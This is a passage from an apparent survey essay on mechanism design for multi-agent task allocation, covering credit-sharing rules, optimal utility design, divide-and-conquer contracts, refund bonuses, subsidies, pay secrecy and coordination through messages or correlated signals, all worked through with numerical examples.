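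The good outcome requires paying the agents 38 for 14 of value. This doesn't matter if the agents are robots whose payoffs are only numbers in a program. A designer paying real money could cut every payment to 14/38 of its size, about 37%, without changing any agent's preference between A and B. But the agent on A would then earn only 0.74 for work worth 2, and it might leave if it had any other use for its time.

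### Misallocated credit in science

A scientific community cannot easily change what a discovery is worth, but it decides how much credit the discovery brings and who gets it. Kleinberg and Oren prove that a community can become more productive when it gives too much credit for fashionable questions or gives famous researchers more than their share, although people often complain about both.

If two researchers can each solve either of two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1, equal sharing leads both to work on the larger one, as in the earlier case of projects worth 10 and 4. Each gets 1.5 there and would get only 1 by switching, so the community gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get if they worked on different problems.

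The community can separate the two researchers by giving the smaller problem more credit than it deserves. If that credit is between 1.5 and 6, it is stable for one researcher to work on each problem. Above 6, both would work on the smaller problem.

It can also split credit for the larger problem unequally, for example 75% to one researcher and 25% to the other for the same achievement. If both worked on it, the less favoured researcher would get 0.75, so that researcher does better working on the smaller problem for 1. The favoured researcher then works on the larger problem alone and collects the whole 3, so the unequal split never takes place.

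Kleinberg and Oren show that when all researchers have the same chance of success on any given project, sharing credit unequally makes every stable assignment optimal. They rank the researchers and give each a far smaller weight than the one ranked just above, so when several people solve the same problem, nearly all the credit goes to the highest-ranked. Each researcher can then ignore those ranked lower and choose the project where they add most to the work of those ranked higher. The researchers therefore end up choosing in order of rank, which produces the best assignment.

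The weights in the proof are very uneven. With ten researchers, success probabilities in tenths and a largest project worth 3, each weight is less than a trillionth of the next larger one. Much smaller differences can be enough, as the 75/25 split shows, but finding them requires knowing all the projects and success rates. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, note that these credit rules must be computed centrally.

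They also point out that real communities may not split credit at all. Two groups that publish the same finding within weeks of each other may both get nearly full credit, since later papers tend to cite both. Suppose there are ten equally able researchers and ten problems, one worth slightly more than the others. If everyone who solves a problem gets full credit, all ten researchers choose the most valuable one, and the community produces about a tenth of what it could. Giving co-discoverers 90% of the credit each does little better, because everyone will still choose the same problem if it is worth slightly over 1/0.9 times as much as the others.

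Carmon and colleagues subtract a "scoop penalty" from a researcher's credit when someone else solves the same problem. For identical researchers, a suitable penalty lowers the worst-case price of anarchy from 2 to below 1.5. Each researcher can apply the penalty knowing only their own chance of success, so no central body has to work out the best assignment.

In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) also argue that in many cases credit cannot be adjusted in enough ways to steer everyone to the right project. They add that Kleinberg and Oren's model leaves out time, so it cannot show when researchers would publish or how much they value an early result. Timing can matter a great deal, since in Bergstrom and colleagues' own model, credit for partial results can slow the solution of a large problem by changing who finds the race worth entering.

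### Computing the best rule

A designer can calculate which sharing rule has the best worst case, instead of comparing familiar rules. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to do this when the designer knows how a task's value grows with the number of agents, but not which tasks will come up or which agents will be able to do them.

Suppose that j agents on a task produce v × w(j), where v is the importance of the task, and the rule pays each of them v × f(j). The designer has to choose the numbers f(1), f(2), …, f(n). For any stable assignment, sort the agents connected with each task into three groups: a agents who work on it now but would not in the best assignment, b agents who would work on it only in the best assignment, and x agents who do both. No agent gains by moving alone to its place in the best assignment. Adding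 up these comparisons over all agents, the sum over tasks of

v × [a × f(a + x) − b × f(a + x + 1)]

cannot be negative. Now look for the smallest number μ, along with a rule f, such that every possible combination of a, b and x satisfies

w(b + x) + a × f(a + x) − b × f(a + x + 1) ≤ μ × w(a + x).

If we multiply each inequality by v and add them up over the tasks, the first terms sum to the best total, the middle terms sum to a nonnegative number, and the right-hand sides sum to μ times the stable total. So the best total is at most μ times the stable total.

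The unknowns are only added together or multiplied by known numbers, so the search is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves quickly. For four agents, it has five unknowns and 33 inequalities. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the answer is exact, so no other rule of this form has a better worst case.

The table shows what fraction of a task's value each agent working on it receives, for up to four agents and tasks like A, which one agent can complete.

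| Rule | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Best rule | 1 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 63% |

The best rule gives each agent on a crowded task slightly less than an equal share of the reward and withholds the rest. In the earlier example of ten agents, one task worth 10 and nine worth 0.99 each, the team produced 10 of a possible 18.91 under equal sharing. Under the best rule for ten agents, only six stay on the large task, and the team produces 13.96.

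Marginal-contribution pay would reach the full 18.91 in that example, but in other cases it can produce less than equal sharing. Suppose Hana can do either of two tasks, P and Q, each worth 1, while Ivo can do only P or a worthless task. If Hana is on P, Ivo would earn nothing by joining her, so he may stay on the worthless task. Hana would earn 1 on either P or Q, so she has no reason to move, and the team produces 1. Under equal sharing, Ivo joins P for half its value, Hana moves to Q to avoid splitting, and the team produces 2.

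The second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) applies the method to vehicles that choose targets, where each vehicle succeeds 80% of the time. For up to ten vehicles, equal sharing guarantees 57% of the best possible total, marginal-contribution pay guarantees 56%, and the best rule guarantees 69%. The worst results in 100,000 random cases were higher, at 74%, 72% and 80%, but the rules ranked in the same order.

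In *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019), Chandan and the same two colleagues apply the method to shared costs, such as delays on a busy road. With 20 agents and costs that grow with the square of the number of users, the worst-case ratio is 24% higher under equal sharing than under the best rule, and 49% higher under marginal-contribution charges. They also caution, citing earlier work, that a rule tuned to improve the worst equilibrium may make the better ones worse.

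Changing the sharing rule helps little when extra agents make each other more productive. Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal sharing is then already one of the best rules, but it guarantees only a fraction n/w(n) of the best total, where w(n) is the value n agents produce together on a task and a lone agent produces 1. If the value grows with the square of the number of agents, a team of four is guaranteed only a quarter of the best total. The guarantee shrinks towards zero as a lone agent's output becomes negligible compared with the team's, as in a threshold task.

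### Measuring contributions and balancing the budget

Every rule except equal sharing requires the designer to judge individual contributions, which can be hard even after the work is done. *Collective credit allocation in science* (2014) addresses this difficulty for co-authored papers with an algorithm that estimates each author's share of the credit as other scientists perceive it. That share may differ from what the author contributed.

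Perceived effort may also be the wrong basis for credit. Ozerturk and Yildirim (2021), in *Credit attribution and collaborative work*, analyse teams whose audience infers how hard each member worked and gives credit in proportion. A planner who could fix the credit in advance would instead draw more effort from the abler members while giving them less credit per unit of effort. The audience cannot commit to such a rule, because once the work is done it rewards the effort it believes each member made.

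These payment rules can also be unfair. Marginal-contribution pay treats identical agents identically, but it can pay two people nothing for a job that either could have done alone. Kleinberg and Oren's ranking pays identical agents different amounts for the same success. *Compensation Design* warns that people may stop taking part if they think a payment rule is discriminatory, which would undo the gain in efficiency.

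The paper also looks for rules that fit a fixed budget when the designer doesn't know what taking part costs each contributor. If the budget is M, it pays each contributor

M × (marginal contribution) / (total value).

Suppose two contributors are worth 10 each alone and 15 together, and the budget is 100. Each has a marginal contribution of 5, so each gets about 33 and the designer keeps the remaining third. Dividing the budget by Shapley value would give them 50 each.

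The Shapley version may have no stable outcome, although sharing a task's own value by the Shapley rule always leaves at least one. The marginal-contribution version always has one, because a contributor whose cost is c gains by joining exactly when the total value with them, multiplied by (1 − c/M), exceeds the total value without them. The total value multiplied by one such factor for each participant therefore rises with every profitable move, so it works like a potential function. No fixed rule that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half the best value. Even so, Parallel, a company that builds a search engine for AI agents, already estimates Shapley values to decide what to pay publishers when agents use their work.

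Budget balance, which means paying out exactly what a task is worth, is the hardest requirement to combine with the others. Paccagnan and colleagues show that if pay depends only on the number of agents on a task, equal sharing is the only balanced rule. In the four-agent example, dropping either condition is enough to make the best assignment stable:

- The designer could pay equally but hold back part of B's value when a fourth agent joins, so that each gets 1.9 instead of 3. The agent on A would then rather keep its 2.
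- The designer could number the agents and, if all four turn up at B, divide its value among agents 1 to 3 only. Agent 4 would then go to A, and no other choice of agent for A would last.

Both rules distribute exactly 14 at the best assignment, whereas rewarding each agent with its marginal contribution would distribute 38. But it is still stable under either rule for all four agents to choose A, because a lone agent on B produces nothing, so no way of sharing B's value can reward the first agent to move there.

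## Adding payments, penalties and guarantees

Besides dividing up a task's value, a designer with other money to spend can pay agents to join a task, penalise them for crowding one, or promise to compensate them if too few others join.

A designer might want only to make a good assignment stable, so that agents stay in it once they reach it. A stricter aim, which economists call *unique implementation*, is to make it the only stable assignment, so that agents can't settle on any other. When agents need each other, this usually costs more than making the assignment stable.

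A two-agent example from *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) shows why. An agent who joins a project alone loses 2, but if both join, each loses 1. An agent who stays out loses nothing. If the designer pays each agent slightly over 1 for joining, it is stable for both to join, but also for both to stay out, because an agent who joined alone would lose 2 and be paid only slightly over 1. To rule this out, the designer has to pay one agent slightly over 2, which makes joining worthwhile whatever the other does. The other agent can then expect the first to join, and will join for slightly over 1. The total payment rises from about 2 to about 3.

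Crowding adds no such cost, because if joining becomes less attractive as others join, a payment that attracts an agent when everyone else has joined is more than enough when fewer have.

### Paying agents in sequence

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when a designer cannot choose which equilibrium the agents play, or cannot offer them different terms. These restrictions are connected because the cheapest way to rule out the bad equilibria is usually to offer agents different terms.

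The method, often called "divide and conquer", puts the agents in order. The designer pays agent 1 enough to join even if nobody else does, agent 2 enough to join if only agent 1 does, and so on, until the last agent gets only enough to join if all the others do. Halac explains that with complementarity, no other payments for joining can achieve unique implementation at a lower total cost. Identical agents therefore get different amounts, and their order is arbitrary.

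When agents differ, the total payment depends on the order in which the designer ranks them. Suppose joining costs Jana and Karl 6 each, and if both join, Jana gains 1 from Karl's company while Karl gains 5 from Jana's. If Jana comes first, the designer pays her 6, enough for her to join alone, and Karl 1, a total of 7. If Karl comes first, he gets 6 and Jana needs 5, a total of 11. Starting with the agent who cares less about company is cheaper because company then replaces most of the other agent's pay. Lester Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves a general version of this for games that have a potential function, including a weighted one. In a network, the best order depends on how much agents value their neighbours' participation and how much their own participation matters to those neighbours, not on how many links each agent has.

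Chan also shows that the method is optimal whether the designer expects the agents to reach the assignment with the highest potential or is more pessimistic. In Halac's example, the potential is higher when both agents join than when neither does only if the payments total more than 3. So relying on log-linear learning to get both agents to join saves no money. It does allow equal payments of slightly over 1.5 each, but the outcome in which neither joins remains stable.

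Eyal Winter applied the idea to teams whose manager sees only whether the whole project succeeded. In the version in *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), each agent has a separate task, and the project succeeds only if every task does. An agent who works always completes the task, while one who shirks still has some chance of completing it.

Suppose three agents each bear a cost of 1 if they work, and a shirker's task still succeeds half the time. If the other two work, an agent's own work raises the project's chance of success from 50% to 100%, so a bonus of 2 on success covers the cost. If only one of the others works, the chance rises from 25% to 50%, and the agent needs a bonus of 4. If neither does, it rises from 12.5% to 25%, and the agent needs 8. To make universal effort the only stable outcome, the manager has to offer bonuses slightly above 8, 4 and 2, or just over 14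 in total. A bonus of 2 each, or 6 in total, would make universal effort stable, but everyone shirking would be stable too.

Tiny differences in agents' costs determine the order of their bonuses but barely change the amounts. With costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. Large differences in pay between colleagues may therefore be very weak evidence of differences in their ability.

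Winter notes that the manager can pay less if the agents work one after another and see what the earlier ones did. Agent 1 then knows that shirking would lead the others to shirk too, cutting the chance of success to 12.5%, so a bonus of 1.14 is enough. Agent 2 needs 1.33 and agent 3 needs 2, for a total of about 4.5.

### Guarantees for the four agents

In the four-agent example, the sequential method requires payments only to the first two agents who leave A for B, since they give up 0.5 and 0.67. The third gains by joining B even without a payment.

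The designer should therefore promise agents 1 and 2 just over 0.67 each for joining B, say 0.68. Promising them 0.51 each would not be enough, because one of them could join B for the money and stay there while the other preferred to keep 0.67 on A. With 0.68 each, joining B is the best choice for agents 1 and 2 whatever anyone else does. Agent 3 can work this out and joins too, since a share of B is worth 4 or 3 and staying on A is worth at most 2. Agent 4 then joins for 3 instead of 2.

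If the designer pays unconditionally, getting all four agents to join B costs 1.36. But agents 1 and 2 need the money only if B fails, so the designer can instead *guarantee* them 0.68 each, payable only if fewer than three agents join B. The reasoning is the same at every step, so all four still join, and the designer pays nothing.

This is possible because the promise depends on what the other agents do. Chan notes that in most such models, a designer who can write such contracts can easily bring about a single equilibrium and keep all the agents' gains. Theorists concentrate on payments that depend only on an agent's own choice because many real designers can use no others. A supplier, for example, may be unable to make one customer's contract depend on another customer's purchases.

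A guarantee also removes the need to treat agents differently. If the designer offers it to all four, at most two can claim it, because a third agent on B completes the task. The designer therefore still pays at most 1.36.

The guarantee ends the coordination failure but not the crowding loss, since all four agents work on B and nobody works on A. To fix this, the designer can add a bonus of just over 1, say 1.01, for an agent who works on A alone. The table shows what each agent then earns if all four have the guarantee.

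| Agents on B | Payoff to each agent on B | Payoff to each agent on A | Who gains by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | An agent on A, who would get 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | An agent on A, who would get 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1 | An agent on A, who would get 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.01 | Nobody |
| 4 | 3 | – | An agent on B, who would get 3.01 |

Every stable assignment now has three agents on B and one on A, and any agent can be the one on A. The same holds if only agents 1 and 2 have the guarantee. The designer pays 1.01, and the total value rises from 12 to 14. The agents receive that extra value, but the designer can recover the bonus by charging every agent about 0.25 regardless of what it does. This charge does not affect any agent's choice between the tasks. The agents on B would then keep about 3.75 each and the agent on A about 2.76.

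The designer could avoid the bonus by combining the guarantee with the earlier rule that holds back part of B's value when a fourth agent joins. Then the best kind of assignment would again be the only stable one, and the designer would pay nothing.

### Refund bonuses

Fundraisers use a similar idea, the *assurance contract*, in which people pledge money towards a project and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a target. This rule, which Kickstarter uses, makes pledging less risky. But someone who expects the project to fail still has no reason to pledge, so nobody pledging can be a stable outcome.

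In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed adding a *refund bonus*, a small sum that the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the pledges fall short. Someone who expects failure gains the bonus by pledging, and someone whose pledge would meet the target gains from the project. If everyone reasons this way, the project succeeds and the organiser pays no bonuses. The guarantee for task B works the same way, where 0.67 is the refund for leaving A and the extra 0.01 is the bonus.

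A refund bonus could greatly change students' incentives to pledge in the Bologna experiments on project funding. Suppose each of the four students could pledge either 33 tokens, an equal share of the target, or nothing. Each earns 206 points if all four pledge, and a student who keeps everything while the project fails has 110. Under the rules of the experiment, a student who pledged to a failed project ended with only 44. A refund would raise that to 110, and a refund with a 5-point bonus would raise it to 115. Pledging would then be better than keeping the tokens, whatever the other three did.

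With several projects, the organiser has to be careful about which ones offer the bonus. Suppose four identical projects all offer it. If each student pledges to a different project, all four fail and each student gets 115 points. No student can do better by switching alone, because two pledges are still not enough to fund a project. The organiser pays 20 points in bonuses even though no project is funded.

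If only one project offers the bonus and the others offer a plain refund, this cannot happen. Any student who has kept their tokens or pledged to a failing project without a bonus gains 5 points by switching to the project with the bonus. So the students can stop switching only when some project has all four pledges. That project may be one without the bonus, because students who have all pledged to it earn 206 points each and have no reason to move. A bonus on one project would also make it stand out, and having one project stand out helped the groups in Bologna.

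These figures assume that students follow their incentives exactly. The Bologna groups had neither refunds nor bonuses, so their behaviour can't confirm the prediction. The bonus also can't exceed 96 points, because the students would then earn more from a failed project than from a successful one.

### Getting every task done

Other teams have to cover jobs that nobody wants. A hospital needs doctors on night shifts, and a country needs them in villages. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Efficient Task Allocation*, study this as a *task allocation game*. Identical agents each pick a task, the agents on a task divide its workload among themselves, and each wants as little work as possible. A task gets done if at least one agent picks it. The designer wants every task done in every stable assignment.

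Gong and colleagues first prove that dividing the workloads differently is not always enough. Suppose two agents face one task with a workload of 1 and another with a workload of 10. However the designer divides the larger task, someone on it must do at least 5, but would do at most 1 after switching to the smaller task. So no agent works on the larger task in any stable assignment. The same argument works for n agents whenever the larger workload is more than n times the smaller one.

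The designer could instead penalise crowding with pointless extra work, which Gong and colleagues call a *dummy workload*. The designer sets a number of places on each task and ranks the agents. If more agents choose a task than it has places, the highest-ranked ones fill the places and share the real work, and the others share the dummy work.

Suppose five agents choose between two tasks with workloads of 1 and 6, and the agents on a task divide its work equally. All five choose the smaller task and do 0.2 each. If the designer instead allows two places on the smaller task and three on the larger one, and threatens surplus agents with 100 units of dummy work, agents 1 and 2 take the smaller task and do 0.5 each. Agents 3, 4 and 5 take the larger one and do 2 each, because any of them who switched would be surplus and have to do the dummy work. This is the only stable assignment, and nobody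 does any dummy work.

The threat costs nothing when there are exactly as many places as agents. But the fixed ranking always gives the same agents the easier work. Gong and colleagues also point out that people resent penalties, and therefore focus on subsidies, which reduce an agent's effective workload.

The simplest subsidy goes to an agent who is alone on a task. Suppose there are four agents and two tasks, each with a workload of 1. Without a subsidy, all four agents choose the same task and do 0.25 each. An agent who switched to the other task would do 1, so a subsidy of just over 0.75 is enough to make one switch. The team then settles with three agents on one task and one on the other.

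A schedule that also covers pairs is cheaper. The table shows the subsidies for each possible split, leaving out the tiny extra amounts that break ties.

| Split of the four agents | Work for each agent | Subsidy for each agent | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.33 in the group of three, 1 for the lone agent | 0 in the group of three, 0.75 for the lone agent | 0.75 |
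| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Starting from a group of four, one agent moves to the empty task for a subsidy of 0.75. The remaining three each do 0.33 of the work. If one of them joins the lone agent, it does 0.5 and receives slightly over 0.17, which leaves it slightly better off. The two agents left behind now do 0.5 each, and either could get back to 0.33 by joining the other pair, so they each need a subsidy of 0.17 to stay. With these subsidies, the 2–2 split is the only stable one, and it costs the designer about 0.67 instead of 0.75. The designer never ends up paying the 0.75 but must keep offering it, because otherwise no agent would leave the group of four.

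Savings can be much larger when the tasks are unequal. With ten agents and workloads of 5 and 2, the best schedule puts eight agents on the larger task and two on the smaller, for a total subsidy of about 0.89. Subsidising only lone agents would cost about 1.8 if the lone agent were on the smaller task and 4.8 if on the larger.

Gong and colleagues prove that their schedule has the lowest total subsidy of any split between two tasks. They also adapt it to agents who differ in how hard they find the tasks. With more tasks, the number of splits to check grows exponentially, and the regular pattern of costs that the two-task proof relies on may disappear. For many tasks, they therefore return to subsidising lone agents, which still guarantees that every task gets done but can be expensive. With ten agents and five tasks of workload 1, this method puts a subsidised agent on each of four tasks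 and costs about 3.6. Subsidies of about 1.67 would be enough to make an even split stable, but might leave other assignments stable as well.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

So far the designer has been able to see who joined each task. Often an employer can see only whether a project succeeded, and agents who were supposed to work on it may have done nothing. The employer can then pay only for success. The smallest payment that makes an agent willing to work, given that the rest of the team is working, is

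cost of the agent's effort / (chance of success with the agent − chance of success without the agent).

Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds, effort costs each agent 10, and each agent who works has an independent 50% chance of making it succeed. A single agent raises the chance of success from 0 to 50%, so the employer must pay 20 on success and expects a profit of 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40. With two agents, the chance is 75%, and each adds only 25 points. The employer must now pay each of them 40 on success and expects a profit of 0.75 × (100 − 80) = 15. Hiring the second agent also doubles the first one's payment on success, because the project can now succeed even if one of them doesn't work.

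The employer would therefore hire one agent, although two would create more value after the cost of effort (75 − 20 = 55, compared with 50 − 10 = 40). A single agent works as hard as it should if it receives the project's whole value, but the members of a team cannot each receive the whole value. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proves that, when returns diminish, an employer's best profit is at least a fifth of the most value that any team could create without the payments exceeding what the project is worth. When agents' efforts are complementary, there is no such limit on the difference.

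An employer with several projects also has to decide who works on which. Putting one agent on each of two projects like the one above gives a profit of 80, while putting both on the same project gives 15. *Multi-Project Contracts* (Alon, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each agent can work on at most one project, and agents differ in their costs and in how much they contribute to each project. The employer assigns agents to projects by paying each agent for the success of one project only. The payment formula gives the amounts, so the hard part is finding the best assignment.

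Alon and colleagues give an algorithm whose profit is always at least a fixed fraction of the best possible, however many agents and projects there are. It covers all projects with diminishing returns and a somewhat wider class. The algorithm deals separately with two kinds of project:

- If one agent accounts for much of a project's profit, little is lost by hiring that agent alone. The algorithm matches single agents to projects so that the total profit is as high as possible.
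- If every agent on a project matters only a little, the algorithm first finds an assignment that may split agents between teams and then converts it into one that doesn't. Finally it removes agents from teams that have become too expensive, since the payments to everyone else fall when a team shrinks.

In *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026) give an algorithm that guarantees about 30% of the best profit from a single project with diminishing returns. An earlier algorithm guaranteed less than 0.4%. The new algorithm needs a way to find the best team for any given prices for the agents' work. If it can only look up how well a given team would do, the guarantee is about 16%. Feldman and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best profit in general, unless every problem in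 the class NP has a fast solution. For one class of projects that allows some complementarity, any fast algorithm's guarantee must shrink exponentially as the number of agents grows.

These results are about making a good assignment stable. Alon and colleagues assume that the employer can pick the equilibrium when there are several. That assumption is fairly safe under diminishing returns but poor for a threshold task. Suppose working on B costs an agent 2 and nobody can see who works. A payment of 2 for success is enough for each of three agents if they all expect the others to work. But an agent who expects the others to shirk knows that its own work would achieve nothing, so no payment for success, however large, would persuade it to work.

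Winter's method has the same limitation. It works only if the project has some chance of succeeding when people shirk, and the less chance it has, the more the method costs. Suppose two workers' effort costs 200 each, and the project succeeds only if both their tasks do. If a shirker's task succeeds a third of the time, the bonuses are 900 and 300. If it succeeds 10% of the time, they are about 2,222 and 222, and at 1% they are about 20,202 and 202.

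A guarantee doesn't solve this problem either, because an agent could join B, do nothing and collect 0.68 when the task failed. Three agents could all join B and shirk because each expected the others to shirk. The coordination failure would then be in their choice of effort rather than their choice of task.

### Secrecy and equal pay

The 900 and 300 in the two-worker example are the cheapest bonuses when each worker can see the other's contract. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that a firm can pay less, and pay workers equally, if it keeps its offers private.

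Suppose the firm tosses a coin and offers worker 1 a bonus of either 900 or 300. Worker 1 sees the offer, but worker 2 knows only the odds. If the offer is 900, worker 1 will work whatever worker 2 does. Worker 2 therefore thinks there is at least a 50% chance that worker 1 will work, and needs a bonus of only 450. Worker 1 knows that worker 2 will work at that bonus, so an offer of 300 is also enough to make worker 1 work. The average cost is 600 + 450 = 1,050, compared with 1,200 when the offers are public.

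The firm can save more by making both workers uncertain about each other's offers. Suppose it chooses with equal probability between three pairs of offers: 900 and 450, 450 and 450, or 450 and 300. A worker who receives 450 cannot tell which of two pairs the firm chose, and in one of them the other worker's offer is enough to guarantee that the other worker makes an effort. The average cost falls to 1,000. With longer lists of such pairs, each worker learns less from their own offer about who has the stronger incentive, and in the limit both get 450.

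A worker who thinks the other is equally likely to work or shirk needs exactly 450 to be willing to work. So a pay policy can deliberately produce the same uniform beliefs that noise produces in a global game.

| Scheme | Bonus for worker 1 | Bonus for worker 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bonuses that leave shirking stable | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Public offers that make work the only stable outcome | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
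| Private offers, worker 2 uncertain | 600 on average | 450 | 1,050 |
| Private offers, both uncertain | 600 on average | 400 on average | 1,000 |
| Private offers, longest chains | 450 | 450 | 900 |

In this model, openness about pay leads the firm to pay identical workers unequally. Halac and colleagues therefore suggest that pay transparency may do little to reduce discrimination, unless firms discriminate for reasons other than incentives. They also find that the firm loses the whole advantage of secrecy if workers can prove to each other what their contracts say, which may help explain why many firms forbid staff to discuss their pay.

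Secrecy works here only because the firm commits itself to the odds. If it simply makes private offers, worker 2 cannot know whether worker 1 got a high one, and the firm would be tempted to save the money. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when all the agents see them, but not when offers are private and an agent who receives a surprising offer assumes that the others' offers have not changed.

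In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yating Yuan (2026) proposes a way to get equal pay at the lowest cost without secrecy. Worker 1 publicly chooses between two contracts. Under "collaborate", each worker gets 303 if the project succeeds. Under "monopolize", worker 1 gets 906 if it succeeds and worker 2 gets nothing. If worker 1 monopolizes and works alone, the project succeeds a third of the time, so worker 1 expects 302, or 102 after subtracting 200 for effort. Choosing "collaborate" and then shirking is worth at most 101, so worker 1's choice of "collaborate" makes sense only if worker 1 plans to work. Worker 2 then works too, and worker 1 earns 103 after effort. The total cost is 606, and nobody receives the monopoly bonus.

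This depends on worker 2 drawing the right conclusion from the option worker 1 turned down. A bad outcome is still stable in the ordinary sense, with worker 1 monopolizing because both workers expect "collaborate" to lead to shirking. Yuan rules it out by assuming that people never choose, or expect others to choose, a plan that another plan always matches or beats. That assumption seems reasonable for two careful workers, but it is more demanding for a large team, where everyone has to trust everyone else's reasoning.

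### Whether the agents believe the promise

Even if the designer never has to pay out on a guarantee, it works only if the agents believe the designer would pay. An agent who doubts this has no reason to be the first to choose B. For the four agents, the designer can remove the doubt by depositing 1.36 with someone they trust. That is enough because at most two agents can claim.

Designers with no money outside the project can't do this. Halac gives an example of a firm that raises 10 from one investor and 20 from another, both of whom could earn 10% safely elsewhere. The project's chance of success is the amount raised divided by 30, so it is certain to succeed if both invest. Paying each 10% would make it stable for both to invest, at a cost of 3. To make this the only stable outcome, the firm has to promise the larger investor 15%, because with that investor alone, the project would have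 only a two-thirds chance of success. The smaller investor then accepts 10%, and the total cost is 4. If the firm started with the smaller investor, it would have to promise that investor 30%, and the total would be 5.

A promise to pay the larger investor 10% even if the project failed would reduce the cost to 3 again, and nobody would ever have to keep it. But the firm's only income comes from the project, so it couldn't pay if the project failed. An outside guarantor with enough money could make the promise instead, which would save the firm 1 and cost the guarantor nothing.

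### Agreements among the agents

The designer sometimes benefits when agents can make deals with each other. Winter shows that when returns increase with each extra worker, equal bonuses are enough if agents can act as a group. In the three-agent example, with bonuses of 2 each, it is stable for everyone to shirk and get an expected payoff of 0.25. But the three would agree to work, because each would then get 1. The larger bonuses of 8 and 4 are needed only if the agents cannot make such an agreement.

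The four agents on tasks A and B are in a similar position. If B fails with two agents on it, the four earn 1.36 from the guarantee and 2 from A, far less than the 12 they would share on B. They could earn more together by letting B fail only if the guarantee were above 5 per agent.

In a task allocation game, the agents' common interest conflicts with the designer's. Under the schedule for two unit tasks, each agent has an effective workload of 0.33. If all four agreed to stay on the same task, each would do 0.25 and the other task would remain undone. An agent who broke the agreement would gain only the tiny extra amount that the designer adds to the subsidy to break ties, so even slight loyalty among the agents, or a slight dislike of moving, could keep them together. The designer can make defecting more attractive by increasing that amount, but must then pay it to all four agents in the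 2–2 split. If it exceeds about 0.03 per agent, the schedule costs more than subsidising a single agent.

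## Coordinating by messages, task ownership or a planner

A designer who can't change payoffs can still change what the agents know, the order in which they choose and which tasks are open to them. In the four-agent example, messages, leaders and shared signals can prevent the coordination failure, in which all the agents choose A. Preventing the crowding loss, in which none of them choose A, requires some control over who may join a task.

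### Messages that cost nothing

*Cheap talk* is a message that doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff, doesn't bind the sender and can't be checked by the listener. Suppose all four agents are on A, and agent 1 announces that it is moving to B and that the others should too. If they believe it and move, agent 1 earns 3 by joining them and 2 by staying, so it has good reason to do what it announced. The others lose nothing if it lied, because three agents are enough for B. But each of them needs two others to move, so the announcement works only if every agent expects the rest to believe it.

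However, messages can't produce the best assignment. Suppose agent 1 promises to take A. If the others believe this and go to B, agent 1 earns 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it. The others can work this out, so they learn nothing from the promise. If the four agents instead shared the total value equally, each would get 3.5 when one of them took A and 3 when nobody did, so the promise would be believable.

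The stag hunt lies between these cases. In the basic version, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hunter who plans to chase hares gains nothing by falsely announcing a stag hunt. In the variant where hare hunters get in each other's way, the lie helps, because the deceived partner leaves the hares alone. Hunters with either plan would then announce a stag hunt, so the partner learns very little from the announcement.

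### Choosing in turn

Agents can learn more from what others do than from what they promise. Suppose the four agents choose one after another, each sees the earlier choices, and nobody can change tasks afterwards. We can work out what they will do by starting with the last agent:

1. The fourth agent joins B if at least two others are there, since it then earns 3 or 4 and could earn at most 2 on A.
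2. The third agent joins B if at least one other is there, because it knows that the fourth will follow.
3. The second agent joins B whatever the first did, because it knows that the third and fourth will follow.
4. The first agent can therefore count on three others going to B. It earns 3 by joining them and 2 by taking A, so it chooses B.

All four agents end up on B. Under Soundy and colleagues' method of choosing in turn, each agent considered only the choices already made, and everyone ended up on A. Here the agents look ahead, which removes the coordination failure but not the loss from crowding.

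The first agent takes a risk, because it earns nothing if the others don't reason this way. Corazzini and colleagues, however, review experiments in which a leader contributes to a shared fund before the other group members decide. Leaders who set a good example can raise the followers' contributions.

### A shared random signal

Sometimes agents know they should do different things but not who should do which. Suppose two agents each choose between a project worth 10 and one worth 6, and agents on the same project share its value equally.

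| | The other takes the 10 | The other takes the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **You take the 10** | 5 | 10 |
| **You take the 6** | 6 | 3 |

Each agent does best on the project that the other doesn't choose, so there are two stable assignments. But each would rather have the larger project, and nothing determines who gets it. If the agents choose at random, in equilibrium each takes the larger project with probability 7/8. The larger project then yields 5 × 7/8 + 10 × 1/8 = 5.625 on average, and the smaller yields 6 × 7/8 + 3 × 1/8 = 5.625 as well. Both agents choose the larger project 77% of the time.

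Now suppose both agents see the same coin toss. Agent 1 takes the larger project on heads, and agent 2 takes it on tails. Each agent earns 10 half the time and 6 half the time, or 8 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because switching projects would reduce the payoff from 6 to 5 for the agent with the smaller project and from 10 to 3 for the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. Each agent receives a signal, which may be related to the others' signals, and no agent gains by departing from the action its signal assigns if the others follow theirs.

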